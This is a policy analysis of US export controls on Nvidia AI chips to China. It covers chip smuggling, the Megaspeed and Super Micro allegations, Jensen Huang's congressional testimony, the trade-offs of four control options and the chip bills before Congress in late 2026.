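A leaky ban can still be useful. If Chinese companies want a million chips and smugglers can supply 300,000, the ban still denies them 700,000. But it achieves less than it seems to, and honest sellers lose business to dishonest ones.

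Feith cites a middle estimate that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. If that is right, smuggling increased China's compute by about half. The estimate is very uncertain, since its upper end is more than five times its lower end.

The largest criminal case so far concerns Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's biggest customers. In March, federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith also cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the military had bought Super Micro servers.

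Chinese companies got other chips without smuggling, through gaps in the rules. The Biden administration had made the limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Feith says that after the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, apparently nothing stopped a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore from buying servers full of Blackwells. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not say publicly that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026. Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres.

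The administration has since closed several of these gaps with rules it issued on 16 November, which McGuire describes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Besides limiting rental, the rules require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They also restore limits meant to stop Chinese shell companies from hiring TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips. McGuire still sees a gap inside the United States, where companies can sell AI chips to Chinese-owned firms without a licence.

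Chip smuggling is a stronger argument for better enforcement than for more sales. Legal H200 sales might put some smugglers of Hopper chips out of business, but they wouldn't remove the demand for Blackwells, which would still be illegal to sell to China.

Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that the government has to help. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help find diverted chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The requirement should make it harder to move a running chip unnoticed, but the software can't show who really controls the company that bought the chip.

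### What is known about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. US investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China. The allegation remains unproven, and both Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Nvidia's defence that the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, wants to know why the administration didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns.

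McGuire thinks there were earlier warning signs, based partly on reporting by The New York Times. In November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. Three weeks before that move, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba and raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

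This history is suspicious, but it doesn't show that chips went to China. If Alibaba only rented chips that stayed in South-East Asia, the rental could have been legal before November's rule. If Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company, its suppliers may have needed licences even if no chip entered China. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence would be a violation regardless of who owned Megaspeed. Until investigators establish which of these happened, it isn't clear which rule failed.

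Huang's account changed over three days. On 1 December he told two House committees in a statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the 11-hour interview, according to Meeks, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion. On 3 December he told senators in public that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). This admission was about smuggling in general, and his written statement that day still said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

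He also became more specific about why Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. According to the Republican majority's summary of the House interview, he didn't know or couldn't recall the reason. He told the Senate that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's staff inspect servers still in their boxes.

The most important policy question is how many chips were involved, and McGuire says Huang couldn't or wouldn't answer it. McGuire also notes reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. If those reports are right, a chipmaker's own blacklist is a weak safeguard, because a blocked customer can buy from someone the chipmaker still supplies.

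The Commerce Department may have to answer some of these questions. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Four ways to keep the controls

The people in this debate have raised four main options. The United States could combine some of them, and tighter equipment controls would fit with any of the other three.

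| Option | How it would work | Main benefit | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Nvidia sells China no AI chips, old or new | Denies China the H200 as well as Blackwells | Nvidia loses the market to Chinese chipmakers | Huawei can't fill the gap soon, and leaks stay small |
| Older chips only (Huang) | Americans get the newest chips first, and China buys older ones | Sales for Nvidia and possibly some lock-in | Adds to China's compute | Holding back the newest chips is enough, and Beijing lets the others in |
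| Surplus only (Mowshowitz) | China buys only what Western buyers don't want | No Western buyer goes short | Adds to China's compute | Officials can tell which chips are surplus |
| Tighter equipment controls (Schneider) | China can't buy, and may struggle to maintain, advanced chipmaking machines | Limits China's own chip output for years | Lost sales for toolmakers, and friction with allies and Beijing | Allies cooperate, and China can't soon copy the machines |

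A full ban would change little at first, since Nvidia has already stopped shipping Hoppers. At the third quarter's rate, Nvidia would lose just under $10 billion in sales a year. Huang thinks the loss is much larger. In 2025 he put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

In his statement to the House, Huang argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry faster, and that the United States can't "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". ABC News says members of the Trump administration support this argument. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, is also against a full ban. Huang accepts that national security requires some boundaries, but he wants American companies to compete within them.

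Huang fears that other countries will be lost to Chinese chips. Feith agrees that American AI technology should dominate world markets, but his best reply is that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong measure of success. He fears that Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then compete with American companies in those other countries.

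Feith also argues that export controls are consistent with light regulation at home. He says the United States never thought free enterprise required it to sell rockets to the Soviet Union. This answers a general objection to export controls, but it doesn't help decide whether an H200 is enough like a rocket to justify controlling it.

Huang is probably right that a permanent ban would help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. In the short run, it would help them only a little, because Beijing is already holding back H200s and steering companies towards domestic chips, and Huawei can't fill its existing orders.

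The main problem with selling China only older chips is one Huang raised himself when he told Patel that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If he is right, keeping the newest generation at home gives limited protection unless Washington also limits how many older chips China can buy. The January rule caps those sales at half of what a company ships to American customers, which is generous for a country with so much less compute.

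The chips that count as "older" also change over time. Once Vera Rubin is Nvidia's leading generation, a rule that always let China buy the previous generation would allow sales of Blackwell chips, which the current rule blocks. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If it does, such a rule could let China buy chips further and further ahead of any it can make.

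Washington could instead tie the limit to Huawei's best chip and let Nvidia sell only what China can already make in large numbers. Nvidia could then compete for customers that Huawei would otherwise serve, while adding much less to China's compute. This would fit Huang's claim that Nvidia's chips mostly replace Chinese ones, but it would rule out the H200 for now, which Feith says is far beyond anything China can produce at scale.

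Mowshowitz suggested that Nvidia might sell China only the chips the West doesn't want, which would prevent Chinese buyers from taking chips away from American ones. But the size of the surplus depends on the price. Suppose Nvidia has 100 H200s, and American companies would buy 60 of them at $30,000 each or all 100 at $20,000. Nvidia could truthfully claim a surplus of 40 at the higher price, but it would have none at the lower one. Officials would have to decide what counts as a fair offer to American buyers before they could call any chips surplus.

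Congress considered something similar in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and that it was dropped from that year's defence bill. The January rule revived part of the idea with its condition about American customers' waiting times.

Selling China only surplus chips would address the shortage in America but not Patel's worry about hackers, because a surplus chip adds as much to China's compute as any other chip. This option therefore makes most sense for someone who thinks the shortage is the main reason not to sell.

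Schneider prefers to focus on tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. He writes in ChinaTalk that the MATCH Act would do three things. It would apply restrictions to all of China, where current rules single out particular companies, so a Chinese firm would gain less by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. It would restrict the servicing of machines already in China, which need spare parts and skilled maintenance. And it would pressure allies by setting a deadline, after which Washington could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

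According to McGuire, the bill would ban the export to China of all ASML deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the older kind that Chinese factories use to make 7nm chips. A ban on new machines would mostly limit China's future factories, while restrictions on servicing could affect existing factories sooner, which matters if the next few years are as critical as Patel suggested.

ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch government says the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and that the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions. Japanese toolmakers would also lose sales.

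China might retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it did over an earlier American rule. Schneider thinks a law is less likely to provoke retaliation than a presidential order, because Trump could tell Xi that Congress had left him no choice. That might help in private talks, but Beijing could still retaliate, hoping Congress would change the law.

The equipment controls have worked best so far, and they are worth tightening whatever Washington decides about the H200. But they can't replace the chip controls, because each Nvidia chip matters more when China can make few of its own.

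### What might Congress pass?

Congress wants to add three bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and introduce measures against renting them remotely. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's. Negotiators have softened it so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned outright from doing so.

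Support for chip curbs was growing before the scandal and grew faster after it. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected that month that such curbs would threaten global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

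Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he first backed them on 3 December, the day he questioned Huang. At the hearing, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now said he supported it.

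Two days later McGuire expected all three to pass by the end of the year. The MATCH Act now looks less certain to pass. IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, who had accused Huang of selling out the country, thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to try to stop it.

None of the three bills would ban the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would write the line between Hopper and Blackwell into law for at least 18 months and let Congress object to individual licences. Whether China gets more H200s would still depend on the Commerce Department, on whether Nvidia decides to resume shipments, and on how many Beijing lets in.
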